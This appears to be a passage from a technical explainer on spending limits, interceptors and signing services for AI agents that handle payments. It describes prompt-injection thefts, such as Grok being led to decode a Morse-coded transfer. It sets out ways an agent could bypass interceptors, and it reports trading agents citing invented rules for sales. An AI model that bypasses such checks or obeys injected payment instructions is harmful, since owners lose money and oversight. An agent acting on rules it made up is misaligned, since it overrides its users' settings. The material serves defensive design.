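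Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that write code, operate a robotic arm and drive a car, but not on agents that make payments. For the coding agent, they used 750 risky instructions in 25 categories and wrote the rules from descriptions of those risks. By their counts, the agent tried to run 422 programs and the rules flagged 333. Most of the 89 unflagged programs were in two categories where the programs did not contain the flaw being tested. Without those two categories, the rules flagged 91%. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 of them harmless and let them run.

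AgentSpec stopped the robotic arm from completing any dangerous instructions in the ten hazard categories. The arm's completion rate for safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The driving agent obeyed the traffic rules in all eight test scenarios. Evaluating the predicates took one to three milliseconds on average, while a whole task took 10 to 25 seconds.

OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, also wrote rules for these agents, but less successfully. For the robotic arm, about 96% of the actions that o1's rules stopped were dangerous, but the rules caught only 71% of the dangerous actions. One rule banned all pouring, even for watering a plant. In the coding tests, some rules protected only the files that had appeared in the examples. A current model would presumably write better rules, but an owner who asks one to block "suspicious recipients" and gives three addresses as examples could still get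 a function that blocks only those three.

### What 48 blocked attacks can show

AEGIS extracts the strings from a tool call and compares them with 22 patterns for signs of attack, such as destructive database commands, access to password files and attempts to override the model's instructions. It then applies the owner's policies, which it stores as JSON Schemas, a standard format for describing what structured data may contain.

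Yuan and colleagues tested the interceptor on 48 attacks, and it blocked all of them. It also wrongly blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. In 1,000 consecutive checks on a local machine, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of checks took less than about 23 milliseconds. A model usually takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so the check adds almost nothing to the wait.

AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in the suite, which shows that it recognises known attacks, including ones deep inside nested arguments. The result gives no basis for estimating how often a new kind of attack would succeed, because Yuan and colleagues selected the attacks from documented techniques, and an attacker who knows the 22 patterns can look for a phrasing that avoids them. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their patterns may miss new variants. Even if the 48 attacks were a random sample of what an agent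 will face, blocking all of them would be consistent with missing up to 6% of future attacks, at the 95% confidence level.

The false-positive rate is also specific to the test. With 500 calls, the true rate for similar work could be between about 0.4% and 2.6%. All six errors occurred because legitimate database queries containing the word OR resembled a common attack. An agent that writes many such queries would be interrupted more often, and one that only pays invoices might never be interrupted for this reason.

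None of the 48 attacks was a payment. Eleven were database attacks, eleven were prompt injections, and the rest involved shell commands, files, deep nesting and data theft. A call that sends 4,000 dollars to a thief's address contains a number and an address, just as an honest payment does, so a search for suspicious text would miss it. The owner's policies would have to catch it. A JSON Schema can cap each payment and list the approved recipients, but it examines one call at a time and can't add up a day's spending. AEGIS limits each agent to 100 requests a minute, but with a cap of 100 dollars per payment and no daily total, an agent could still spend 10,000 dollars a minute.

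### DX Terminal Pro: 3,505 agents with real money

Evidence from agents that handle real money is harder to find. In *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day trading tournament that their own organisation, DXRG, ran on Base in early 2026. Interim deposit figures appeared in the title of a press release, *DXRG.AI Announces 1,500+ Traders Just Handed $6.1M to AI Agents* (2026). By the end, users had funded 3,505 agents with more than 5,000 ether.

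Each user's ether sat in a vault, a smart contract from which one agent could trade. The agents traded 12 memecoins, tokens whose price depends almost entirely on popularity, and paid a 2.3% fee on every swap. Users could write a strategy, adjust settings, pause the agent and withdraw uninvested ether, but not pick individual trades. Software called the model about 12 to 15 times an hour for each agent. Each time, the model had to return exactly one tool call, to buy, sell or only record an observation. All the agents used Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from 2025. Over the three weeks, they made 7.5 million calls to the model and roughly 300,000 on-chain actions, with a trading volume of about $20 million.

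DXRG enforced some of the users' settings in software and only described others to the model.

| Control | How it worked | If the model ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum trade size, from 5% to 100% | Hard check | The trade could not settle as submitted |
| Maximum slippage, from 0.1% to 50% | Hard check | The trade could not settle as submitted |
| List of allowed token pairs | Hard check | The trade could not settle as submitted |
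| Sufficient balance and minimum amount received | Hard check | The trade could not settle as submitted |
| Five sliders, including preferred trade size and trading activity | Text in the prompt | The trade went ahead if it passed the hard checks |
| The user's written strategy | Text in the prompt | The trade went ahead if it passed the hard checks |

Trade size appears in both groups. Agents on the lowest slider setting spent about 2% of their available ether per purchase and agents on the highest spent about 95%, so the slider did influence the model. But a user who chose the lowest setting and left the maximum trade size at 100% had no guarantee that the agent wouldn't spend the entire balance on one purchase.

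Before the launch, Barton and colleagues revised the prompt 24 times in about three weeks. Their best-known change dealt with rules that the model made up. In early tests, 57% of decisions to sell cited a nonexistent rule, such as "Hierarchy rule #2". After they removed wording that sounded like law, told the model that its earlier decisions were context and not precedent, and banned invented rules and thresholds, the share fell to 3%. They got such figures by having another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, label samples of the agents' written reasoning.

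No hard check would have stopped those sales, because a sale made for an imaginary reason can still have a permitted size, token and slippage. The prompt fixed most of the problem but couldn't guarantee that it wouldn't happen again.

Other revisions show that a prompt can have unpredictable effects, whereas a cap in software works the same way wherever the prompt describes it. When the researchers moved one sentence about the 2.3% fee from the eighth paragraph to the first, the share of reasoning samples that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%. Agents began to pass up trades because of the cost, until the researchers put the fee next to the tokens' much larger typical daily price swings. Another version suggested how often agents at each activity level should only observe. The model treated these suggestions as targets, and agents on the highest activity setting traded on 8.3% of calls,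 compared with 10.7% for agents on the middle setting.

The tournament's headline figure is a settlement success rate of 99.9%, meaning that the network carried out nearly all the trades that DXRG submitted. Barton and colleagues calculate this rate only over outputs that the software could parse and that had passed the policy checks, so it does not measure how often the model proposed a bad trade. The rate could still have been 99.9% if the model had produced nine invalid trades for every valid one.

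*APEX* (2026), a payment system for agents that buy access to web services, uses the opposite convention and counts requests blocked for exceeding the budget as unsuccessful. This is why its success rate was 52.8% with spending rules switched on. The rules cut spending by 27.3%, as intended. Comparing 52.8% with 99.9% therefore doesn't show which system enforces its rules better.

A separate 99.9% figure comes from an internal test in which models had to construct an ordinary token swap on Ethereum. Claude 4 succeeded in 87% of attempts in May 2025, and Claude 4.6 in 96% in March 2026. With the same kind of prompts, validation and guards as in DX Terminal Pro, the success rate rose to 99.9%. Failures fell from 13% to 4% with the newer model, and to 0.1% with the added prompts and checks. Barton and colleagues changed the prompts and checks together, so the test can't show how much each contributed.

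Valid trades could also lose money. Among groups of active users, the highest share to finish in profit was only 41%, for the 87 owners who used the sliders and strategy settings but never the chat. This is in-policy loss on a large scale, since every step satisfied the rules but buying and then selling a token cost 4.6% in fees alone. The hard checks also examined each trade separately, so they did not prevent waves of agents from buying or selling the same token within minutes.

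### How a payment can get past an interceptor

An interceptor checks the arguments of a tool call, but the resulting transaction may have effects that the arguments don't suggest. The corrected swap request specifies 20 dollars, two approved tokens and the firm's own wallet. If the tool has a bug or somebody has tampered with it, the transaction it builds could also authorise a stranger to withdraw USDC later. The interceptor will already have approved the request, so only a check on the transaction's effects would reveal the problem.

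Code is even harder for an interceptor to check. If the agent has a tool that runs Python, the interceptor receives a program instead of a payee and an amount. Wang and colleagues' predicates inspect the program's text, for instance to see whether it contacts a website outside an approved list. The researchers call this an initial safeguard that could be more accurate. A program can assemble the website's address from fragments or download it, leaving nothing in the text for the predicates to match.

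Most interceptors also run on the agent's side. AEGIS makes its decisions in a separate service, but it catches tool calls inside the same program as the agent. An agent that can run code there could bypass it by restoring the original library functions or contacting a service directly, and Yuan and colleagues state that AEGIS does not defend against calls made outside the library it modifies. Sankar and colleagues used a proof assistant, software that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that their monitor applies its rules correctly. Their guarantee holds only if every call that matters passes through the monitor and the monitor receives accurate information about the outside world.

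An interceptor for tool calls also doesn't stop an agent from persuading a person to pay. An agent that has read a forged invoice can tell the owner that the translator has changed banks and now wants payment at a new address. Sankar and colleagues tested attacks in which the agent's written reply caused the harm. In customer-service and travel tasks, these attacks succeeded in 30.2% of runs with the monitor and 41.0% without it.

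An agent that can read the private key can bypass the interceptor by signing transfers itself. DX Terminal Pro limited this danger through its vault contracts, which gave the agent's side a restricted role that could submit swaps but not withdraw funds, change settings or call other contracts. An agent that evaded every check on its output could still have traded badly, but it could not have used that role to send the user's ether to a stranger.

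## How spending limits are defined and counted

A programmer who turns "never spend more than 100 dollars a day" into software has to decide when a day begins, whether an unconfirmed payment counts, and what a token is worth in dollars. These choices affect how much the agent can spend. For example, if the limit resets at midnight, the agent can spend 100 dollars at 11:59 p.m. and another 100 dollars at 12:01 a.m. without breaking the rule.

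### What each kind of limit bounds

| Limit | Example | Loss it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap per transaction | 50 dollars per payment | One wrong or forged payment | Any number of 50-dollar payments |
| Cap per period | 100 dollars a day | The loss in one day | The same loss every following day |
| Total budget | 1,000 dollars for the task | Everything the agent can lose | Losing it all in the first minute |
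| Rate limit | 3 payments an hour | The number of payments before somebody notices | The size of each payment |
| Recipient allowlist | Ten approved suppliers | Payments to strangers | Overpaying a supplier, or paying one whose key a thief holds |
| Contract allowlist | The USDC contract and one exchange | Calls to unknown contracts | Harmful calls to an approved contract |
| Asset limit | USDC only | The wallet's other assets | All the USDC |
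| Expiry | Authority ends after 30 days | Losses after that date | Losses before it |

Each limit leaves a gap that another can close. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark of payment authorisation for agents, includes a policy that allows payments of up to $50,000 to any recipient. The benchmark therefore counts every transfer under that policy as permitted, even if the money goes to a thief instead of a supplier.

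*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a theft that a spending cap or a list of approved recipients could have stopped. An attacker sent a membership token to the wallet of the chatbot Grok, which expanded Grok's permissions, and then had Grok decode a transfer instruction written in Morse code. Bankrbot, a bot with wallet access, followed the instruction and sent the attacker tokens worth about $150,000. A cap or recipient list helps only if outsiders can't loosen it, and this attacker was able to loosen Grok's permissions.

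A cap per period limits total spending only if the agent's authority to spend has an end date. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) calculates the most an agent can spend as *p · n*, where *p* is the cap and *n* is the number of periods that overlap the time the authority lasts. A 30-day authority that starts at noon overlaps 31 calendar days, so a cap of 100 dollars per calendar day permits 3,100 dollars in total.

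The end date also has to apply to the transfer itself. In an example from You and colleagues, a buyer approves a coffee purchase of up to 25 dollars by Friday. The wallet signs a permit, a message that gives another account an allowance to withdraw tokens. The permit lists the merchant, 25 USDC and Friday, as the buyer approved, but Friday is only the deadline for submitting the permit. The resulting allowance never expires, so anyone who steals the merchant's key a month later can send the 25 USDC to any address. USDC also supports ERC-3009, a standard in which the signature fixes the recipient and the period in which the transfer must happen.

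### Spending that a counter misses

A running total also has to include allowances, because the approved spender can use them without contacting the agent's software. Circle counts an approval at its full amount as soon as the agent submits it. If an agent approves 50 USDC for a swap that uses only 20, it has still used 50 of its limit. This is cautious, but Circle's checks don't cover allowances that existed before the owner set the limit.

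Other gaps come from how the software reads a transaction. Privy, a wallet provider, lets owners cap the total amount transferred in the transactions a wallet signs. If the software can't decode a transaction with the format the owner supplied, it records the amount as zero and the cap never applies. The total also covers only some of Privy's signing methods and excludes payments made through its combined sign-and-send method. An owner can test for both gaps by sending a small payment through every available route and checking that the total rises each time.

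### When a day begins

The simplest daily cap resets at midnight, like the automaton described earlier. With a 100-dollar cap, an agent can spend 100 dollars at 23:59 and another 100 at 00:01, for a total of 200 dollars in two minutes. Any limit that resets at a fixed time has this problem. PolicyLayer, for example, resets its daily limit at midnight and its hourly limit on the hour, so an agent can spend twice either limit around a reset.

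A rolling window instead adds up the payments of the 24 hours before each request. An agent that uses up a 100-dollar limit at 23:59 has to wait until 23:59 the next day. The software has to store the time and amount of each recent payment, as Kova's *SpendingLimitRule* does. For each request, it drops the entries older than 24 hours, subtracts them from a running total and adds the new amount. At 16 bytes per entry, 1,000 payments a day take up 16 kilobytes. This is negligible on a server, but on a blockchain the agent pays a fee for every value a contract stores. A version that needs less storage keeps one total per hour and adds the current hour to the previous 24. It stores only 25 numbers, and its only error is that it counts some payments for up to an hour too long.

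The token bucket, a method from computer networking, needs just two stored numbers. (These "tokens" are units of permission, not cryptocurrency.) Shenker and Wroclawski (1997), in *General Characterization Parameters*, describe a bucket by its depth, here called *B*, and the rate *r* at which it fills. In a version for payments, the software stores the bucket's level and the time of the last update, and does this for each request:

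```
level := min(B, level + r × (now − last))
last  := now
if amount ≤ level:  allow, and level := level − amount
otherwise:          refuse
```

For example, a bucket might hold at most 50 dollars and refill at 50 dollars a day. It is full at 09:00, when the agent pays 40 dollars, leaving 10. By 15:00 the level has risen to 22.50 dollars, so the software refuses a payment of 30 dollars. The agent can make that payment at 18:36, when the level reaches 30 dollars.

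Over any time *t*, the agent can spend at most

*B + rt*

because, as course notes from Emory University explain, the bucket holds at most *B* at the start and gains *rt* during the interval. *B* therefore limits a sudden theft and *r* limits a slow one. An owner who sets *B* to 100 dollars and *r* to 100 dollars a day may expect a daily limit of 100, but the formula gives 200 for a 24-hour period.

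| Method | What the software stores | Most the agent can spend in any 24 hours | Long-run average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar day, cap of 100 | A date and a total | 200 | 100 |
| Rolling 24 hours, cap of 100 | Every payment in the window | 100 | 100 |
| Token bucket, *B* = 100, *r* = 100 a day | A level and a time | 200 | 100 |
| Token bucket, *B* = 50, *r* = 50 a day | A level and a time | 100 | 50 |

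The rolling window is the obvious choice for a firm that pays a few invoices a day, because it enforces the limit the owner probably meant and the list of payments stays short. The bucket suits agents that make thousands of tiny payments, or contracts where storage is expensive.

### Two requests at the same time

All three methods fail if the software checks the total and updates it in separate steps. Suppose the firm's agent starts two 60-dollar payments at once. Both checks read a total of zero and approve the payment, so the firm pays 120 dollars despite its cap of 100. Privy updates the total only after signing. It warns that simultaneous requests can therefore exceed a cap, and describes its caps as disaster prevention rather than strict enforcement. If twenty requests of 100 dollars arrive together, a cap of 100 could let through 2,000. *APEX* counts only payments that have settled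 or whose payment token the agent has used, so its daily total leaves out payments still in progress.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) measured this kind of race in spending on model calls. Three agents shared a budget of 60 units, and each made a call that cost 23. Each agent checked the budget before its call and recorded the cost afterwards. In each of 30 trials, they spent a total of 69 units. When Khan added a lock, which lets only one agent use the budget at a time, and had each agent reserve its estimated cost before its call, none of 30 trials went over budget.

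The reservations also blocked a call that the budget could have covered. Each agent reserved 31 units because it couldn't know the exact cost beforehand. Two calls would have cost 46 units, but two reservations would have come to 62, so only one agent could proceed. Ordinary payments mostly avoid this problem because the software knows the amount before it signs, and only the network fee is uncertain.

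### Reserve, execute, then settle or release

A reservation works only if checking the remaining money and setting some aside happen as one atomic step, so no other request can run in between. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, distinguishes a reservation from a preliminary check, which can reject a request that is too large but doesn't hold money for one that fits.

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, build a full ledger on this idea. Their ledger budgets the text tokens that models process, not money, but the same accounting works for payments. Before each model call, the software reserves the most that the call could use. It then sends the call, records the actual use, returns the rest, and checks the result before the agent receives it. At every moment the ledger satisfies

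*H = S + P + A*<sub>node</sub> *+ A*<sub>ordinary</sub> *+ A*<sub>recovery</sub>

where *H* is the overall cap, *S* is settled use and *P* is reserved for calls in progress. The three *A* terms are unspent amounts: those assigned to subtasks, those not yet assigned, and a separate pool for recovering from failures. Retries can't refill the recovery pool, so an attacker gains no new budget by causing errors.

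In one test, Chen and colleagues padded tool results with up to 512 kilobytes of useless text. At that size, an agent without the defence used about 913,000 tokens, compared with roughly 211,000 for an agent with it, while task success was 3 percentage points lower. The test covered the whole defence, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the ledger.

A payment ledger with one agent and no recovery pool needs only the equation *H = S + P + A*. Under a 100-dollar cap, the ledger handles the two 60-dollar invoices as follows.

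| Event | Settled (*S*) | Reserved (*P*) | Available (*A*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the period | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Software reserves 60 for the first invoice | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Second request for 60 arrives, and the software refuses it | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| If the first payment succeeds | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| If the first payment reverts | 0 | 0 | 100 |

### Payments that stay pending or fail

If signing fails, no valid transaction exists and the software can release the reservation immediately. After signing, releasing it early is dangerous because, as You and colleagues point out, a signed transfer stays valid until the account uses the transfer's sequence number, and anyone with a copy can broadcast it. *AESP* therefore keeps counting the money toward the limit after the signed transaction has left the signing software.

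A reverted transaction has used up its sequence number, so it can't execute later. Once the network finalizes the block, the software can return the amount to the budget and charge only the fee. Privy instead counts reverted payments as spent. The owner loses no money that way, but a failed 100-dollar payment blocks the wallet for 24 hours.

A transaction that stays pending is harder to handle, because the agent may conclude that it failed and ask to pay again. Chen and colleagues, like Sankar and colleagues, keep counting a call whose outcome is unknown, and they don't repeat it until they know what happened. *Agent libOS* charges the maximum when it has no better measurement. Payment software can usually settle the outcome by signing a replacement with the same sequence number and a higher fee, such as a transaction that sends nothing. Once the replacement is final, the software can release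 the original amount.

This doesn't work for ERC-3009 payments, which don't depend on the account's sequence number. If the agent signs a second 40-dollar authorisation for the same invoice, the recipient can collect both, so the budget has to count 80 dollars. Each authorisation has an end time, after which the software can check whether the recipient collected the money and release the reservation if not.

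Pending payments can also let an agent exceed a rolling 24-hour limit. Suppose the agent signs a 100-dollar payment on Monday morning and it is still pending on Tuesday morning. If the software counts from the time of signing, the payment then drops out of the window and the agent can sign another. Both may then execute within minutes of each other. To prevent this, the software should keep the reservation until the payment's outcome is final and start the 24 hours when the payment executes.

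### One shared counter or several copies

When several agents share a budget, their software needs a single count of what they have spent. Microsoft discovered this while testing TokenOps, its system for limiting what agents spend on model calls. Two agents ran as separate programs under a joint cap of 2 dollars, but each kept its own count in memory, so together they could spend 4 dollars while every check passed. The developers fixed this by moving the count to a shared ledger.

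TokenOps offers two ways to use that ledger. In strict mode, an agent reads the shared count before every call, which takes one trip across the network. By default, it reads a local copy and updates the shared count just after the call, which is faster, but the copy can be out of date. Suppose five payment agents share a cap of 100 dollars, pay at most 10 dollars at a time and update the shared total after each payment. If all five read a total of 90 dollars at the same moment, they can bring it to 140. A strict read is worth the delay for payments, since a blockchain payment already takes seconds to confirm, but the read and the reservation must still be one atomic step.

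The owner can avoid a shared counter by giving each agent its own part of the budget. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) requires the parts to total no more than the whole budget, and returns any money an agent hasn't spent to a common pool when the agent finishes. *Concordat* (2026), a programming tool for agents, subtracts each part from the budget of the agent that hands it out. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent with 100 dollars could hand out −50 and have 150 left. The developers fixed this in the next version, and any payment software that accepts amounts from a model should also check for negative amounts.

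### Dollar limits on tokens whose price moves

A dollar cap on ether or a memecoin is only as accurate as its price source. If the software uses a price of 2,500 dollars for ether, a cap of 100 dollars allows a transfer of 0.04 ether. If that price is out of date and ether has risen to 3,000, the agent sends 120 dollars' worth. In general, the true value of the largest permitted transfer is

cap × (true price ÷ price the software uses)

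so an attacker benefits from making the price look too low. This is easiest with a thinly traded token. If the attacker sells enough to push the price from 1 dollar to 10 cents, and the software reads the price at that moment, a 100-dollar cap permits a transfer of 1,000 tokens instead of 100. Once the price recovers, those tokens are worth 1,000 dollars.

Ghosh allows for some error by treating each price as a band around a nominal price *p*, from *p*(1 − β) to *p*(1 + β). An owner can apply this to a cap by valuing outgoing tokens at the top of the band. With β at 5%, the software would value ether at 2,625 dollars and allow about 0.038 ether. This protects against a price that is up to 5% out of date, but not against a tenfold manipulation. For thinly traded tokens, a second cap on the number of tokens is safer because it doesn't depend on a price.

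The software also needs a rule for missing prices. Cobo's *Spend limits*, the documentation for a wallet aimed at agents, states that the software skips the dollar limit if no price is available. An agent could then send any amount of an unpriced token unless another limit stopped it. Refusing the payment would be safer, but an outage at the price source would then block legitimate payments too.

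### Eight checks, and one matching policy is enough

*AESP* sets separate limits for each asset, in that asset's own units, so it doesn't need prices. Its policy engine runs eight checks in a fixed order. The table applies the design's reference policy to a 40-USDC invoice that arrives at 14:00. The agent has spent 420 USDC in the past 24 hours and has another 50 USDC reserved.

| Check | Reference policy | The translator's payment |
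|---|---|---|
| 1. Amount per transaction | At most 100 | 40: pass |
| 2. Time of day | 09:00 to 21:00 | 14:00: pass |
| 3. Recipient | Ten approved addresses | On the list: pass |
| 4. Blockchain | Three approved chains | Base, on the list: pass |
| 5. Method | Four approved methods | Transfer, on the list: pass |
| 6. First payment | Needs review | The agent has paid under this policy before: pass |
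| 7. Balance afterwards | At least 10 | 260: pass |
| 8. Budget | 500 a day, 2,000 a week, 5,000 a month | 420 + 50 + 40 = 510: fail |

The engine refers the payment to the owner, who has 30 minutes by default to approve it. If the payment had passed, the engine would have reserved the 40 USDC in the same step as the eighth check, so two requests could not have used the same remaining budget.

Some checks are weaker than they sound. The sixth tests only whether the agent has ever made a payment under this policy, so a new recipient gets no review after the first payment to anyone. An empty list of recipients, chains or methods allows all of them. The daily and weekly budgets use rolling windows, but the monthly budget covers a calendar month. An agent that spends 500 on four days out of every seven can therefore spend 9,000 in the 30 days around the end of a month, despite the monthly limit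 of 5,000.

An owner can give an agent several policies, and the engine approves a payment if any one of them allows it, so adding a policy never restricts the agent further. Suppose one policy lets the agent pay listed translators up to 100 USDC a day, and another, meant for emergencies, lets it pay anyone up to 500. A manipulated agent can then send 500 USDC to a thief under the emergency policy, even though the thief is not on the list of translators.

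The engine keeps one running total per agent and asset and checks each policy's cap against that total, so caps add up only across different assets. The two policies above therefore permit 500 USDC a day, not 600. If the owner instead writes two policies of 100 USDC a day, one for translators and one for web hosting, a payment of 70 USDC to a translator leaves only 30 for hosting. But *AESP* treats the same token on another blockchain as a separate asset, so daily caps of 100 USDC on each of three chains permit 300 USDC in total.

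When a global limit and a limit for one blockchain both apply, Circle enforces the stricter one, so adding a second limit can only tighten the rules. In *AESP*, by contrast, a strict new policy has no effect until the owner changes or removes any looser policy already in force.

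## Signing services: keeping the key and the rules away from the agent

An agent that holds its own private key can get around every limit described so far, because it can sign a transfer that no counter records. A signing service holds the key instead. The agent sends the service unsigned transactions, and it signs only those the spending policy allows.

Suppose the firm's agent wants to pay the translator's 40 USDC invoice this way. Its software builds the transaction, leaves out the signature and sends it with a credential that identifies the agent. The service then takes these steps:

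1. It checks the credential and looks up the wallet and policy that belong to it.
2. It copies the transaction into memory that the agent can't change.
3. It decodes the copy and reads the translator's address and the amount from the data field.
4. It evaluates the policy and reserves 40 dollars of the budget in the same step.
5. It signs the copy, or refuses and reports which rule the payment broke.

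Copying the transaction into the signing service's own memory prevents an attacker from changing it between the check and the signature. text/plain's *The Blind Doorkeeper Problem, or, Why Enclaves are Tricky* (2024), an article about protected code in Windows, warns that an attacker can change any value that the code hasn't first copied into its own memory. Without the copy, a service could check a payment of 40 dollars but sign one for 4,000 dollars.

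A thief who steals the agent's credential can spend only what the policy allows, and the owner can cancel the credential within seconds. If the thief instead stole the private key of an ordinary Ethereum account, they could spend everything in it. The owner can't change that key, so they could only try to move the money first.

The service also has to check every kind of signature it can produce. If it checked transactions but signed any message, the agent could get it to sign a permit authorising withdrawals of any size.

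### A separate process on the owner's machine

The simplest signing service is a second program on the agent's computer. The owner has to trust the operating system to keep the two programs apart, and it can't do that reliably if both run under the same user account. In WDK, a toolkit for building wallets, the signing program accepts connections only from the user account that owns it. This blocks other users, but not an agent running under the owner's account. The agent should have its own account and a channel to the signing program that carries only payment requests.

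The payments company MoonPay (2026) released the Open Wallet Standard in March 2026, with contributions from more than 15 organisations, including PayPal, Circle and the Ethereum Foundation. Agents call a function to get signatures, so that developers no longer leave private keys in configuration files and logs. According to the project's overview, *OWS*, the software evaluates the policy, decrypts the key, signs, wipes the key from memory and returns the signature. The policy check applies only to requests made with an agent's API key, so the owner should never give the agent the wallet's own passphrase.

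However, all of this happens in the same process as the agent's code. Ledger Insights' *MoonPay opensources wallet standard for AI agents with help from PayPal, Ethereum* reports that the specification lists compromised process memory as "not fully mitigated in the current in-process model". A model that can only return text and tool calls has no access to that memory, but an agent that can run code in the process might. The standard treats a separate process as optional.

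Open Wallet Standard's *SDK CLI* explains that creating an agent's API key also requires the owner's passphrase, because the software encrypts a copy of the wallet's recovery phrase under the new key. An agent therefore can't issue itself a second key with a looser policy. But the API key it already has can decrypt a copy of the recovery phrase, which is another reason to keep the signing software in a process that the agent can't read.

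Open Wallet Standard's built-in rules don't include spending limits. Its *ows-core 1.4.0* code defines three rules: a list of permitted blockchains, an expiry date, and a list of contracts for which the wallet may sign structured messages such as permits. A sample policy in the code's tests, named "Base Agent Safety Limits", allows the Base blockchain until the end of 2026. An agent under this policy could send the whole balance to anyone.

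An owner who wants to cap spending at $100 a day has to supply a program that receives each transaction and returns "allow" or "deny". For a USDC payment, the program has to decode the transaction's data field itself. It also has to keep its own running total, because the library passes it a `daily_total` field but reserves that field for future use and custom tools.

### A secure enclave

A secure enclave is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from its administrator. Coinbase keeps the keys of its developer wallets in enclaves at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and built its Agentic Wallets on the same platform. *Introducing Agentic Wallets* (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026) lists caps per session and per transaction among the wallets' controls.

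As AWS describes the system, a developer has one credential for Coinbase's ordinary servers and a separate key for the enclave. The servers check the credential and pass the request to the enclave, which checks the key. Someone who controlled the ordinary servers could block a request but couldn't forge one. Before signing, the enclave's program makes sure that the wallet's rules, such as those on destination and amount, have run. Signing typically takes less than 200 milliseconds.

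The enclave has no disk, so the wallet keys are stored outside it, encrypted. When the enclave starts, the AWS software that divides up the machine computes fingerprints of the enclave's program and signs them. AWS's key-management service checks that these fingerprints match the expected ones before it helps decrypt the keys. If an attacker replaced the program with one that skipped the policy check, the fingerprints wouldn't match and the new program would get no keys, unless the attacker could also change the list of expected fingerprints. This procedure, called attestation, identifies the program but doesn't show that its rules are correct.

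The owner still has to trust AWS's hardware, AWS's key service and Coinbase's program. The key service is the enclave's only outside connection, so an outage of that service can stop payments. Ethereum IPTF, an Ethereum Foundation task force that advises institutions, recommends against enclaves if a key's safety must not depend on particular hardware vendors or cloud operators. It also recommends against them where attackers might have physical access to the machine or work out secrets from the processor's behaviour.

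Daily caps are harder for an enclave to enforce than per-transaction caps. An enclave of this type has no lasting storage and can't contact a time server, so software outside it has to supply the running total and the time. If that software resubmitted yesterday's total, the enclave would approve another 100 dollars. The enclave can prevent this by numbering and signing each total, as long as the latest number is stored where nobody can change it back to an earlier one.

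A per-session cap leaves a similar gap. With a cap of 50 dollars, an agent can spend 500 dollars over ten sessions, so the owner needs to know who can start a new session. Coinbase's developer platform also lets customers export private keys. An exported key can sign transactions without the enclave and its policy, so the agent's credential should not include the right to export.

Reppel and Nickerson call the wallets non-custodial, while according to Coinbase's documentation, private keys stay in its infrastructure. Both can be accurate. The design prevents Coinbase's staff from reading the key, but an owner who hasn't exported it needs Coinbase's servers to spend the money.

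### A key split among several machines

Software can also divide a key so that no single machine can use it. To split a key *k* in two, it picks a random number *a* and computes

*f(x) = k + ax*

modulo a large prime number. One machine stores *f*(1) and the other *f*(2). Either value alone reveals nothing about *k*, because every possible *k* fits it for some *a*. Together they give *k* = 2*f*(1) − *f*(2).

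This method, Shamir secret sharing, protects a key in storage, but a computer has to reassemble the key before signing. Privy's *Secure enclaves* describes a wallet service that reassembles the key only inside an enclave. An attacker who breaks into one of the service's storage systems gets a share that is useless by itself, but breaking into the enclave during signing exposes the whole key.

In multi-party computation, the machines produce a signature without ever putting the key together. The arithmetic is simplest for a type called a Schnorr signature, whose main part is *s = r + ek*, where *r* is a secret number for one use and *e* depends on the message. If the machines hold *k*₁ and *k*₂, which add up to *k*, and choose *r*₁ and *r*₂, which add up to *r*, each can compute its own part:

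*s*₁ = *r*₁ + *ek*₁  and  *s*₂ = *r*₂ + *ek*₂

The two parts add up to *s*. Ordinary Ethereum accounts use ECDSA, a different signature scheme whose parts can't simply be added, so the machines have to exchange more messages.

Circle splits keys this way for its Agent Wallets, and signing requires both shares. Neither Circle nor an attacker who breaks into Circle can move the money without the user's side. The agent never receives a share, but it makes its requests through the user's side, so if an attacker manipulates the agent, only Circle's policy check can stop the payment.

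The coverage of the policy matters as much as the split. Circle enforces transfer caps on USDC and the euro stablecoin EURC, but the wallet can also hold ether and other tokens. The default cap is 100 USDC a month. A list of permitted contracts covers only one blockchain, and it restricts which contracts the agent can call but not whom those calls can authorise to withdraw tokens. An owner who permits the USDC contract should therefore also restrict recipients. The policies don't work on test networks, so an owner has to test them with small real payments.

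Splitting a key between two machines that must both sign makes theft harder but outages more likely. If each machine is offline 1% of the time, the wallet is unable to sign about 2% of the time. A wallet that needs any two of three machines is unable to sign only about 0.03% of the time, but a thief has three pairs of machines to choose from. These figures assume that the machines fail independently. Machines that run the same program in the same cloud can fail together, and one flaw may let an attacker into all of them.

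A split key also gives little protection if one central server decides what the machines sign, because an attacker who controls the server can get any transaction signed. Silence Laboratories' *Architecture* describes a network without such a server, where every machine authenticates the request and evaluates the policy itself, inside an enclave, before it takes part in signing.

Vincent, a system from the company Lit Protocol, also combines split keys with enclaves. Blockworks' *Onchain AI agents move from demo to deployment* reported that, at Vincent's early-access launch, the enclaves acted only after a policy check on a blockchain had passed. Each application's developers write its policies, such as a spending cap or a list of tokens, and users adjust them. Lit Protocol's *User Owned Guardrails for AI Agents* adds that policies can use outside data, for example to shrink trades when prices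 swing. Because developers write the policies, users have to trust them as well as the network. Lit also leaves protection against trading bots and outdated prices to these developers, so some Vincent applications may not limit slippage.

| Where the key is | What the owner has to trust | If an attacker breaks in | If it goes offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate process on the owner's machine | The operating system and the owner's own upkeep | Control of the computer gives the attacker the whole key | Payments stop until the owner restarts the program or restores a backup |
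| Secure enclave | The hardware maker, the cloud operator and the enclave's program | Control of the enclave gives the whole key; control of the server around it allows the attacker to block requests | Payments stop until the provider recovers, unless the owner has exported the key |
| Split key, both of two machines needed | That no attacker controls both | One share is useless, but both can sign anything | Either machine's failure stops payments |
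| Split key, any two of three needed | That no attacker controls two | One share is useless, but any two can sign anything | One machine can fail without stopping payments |

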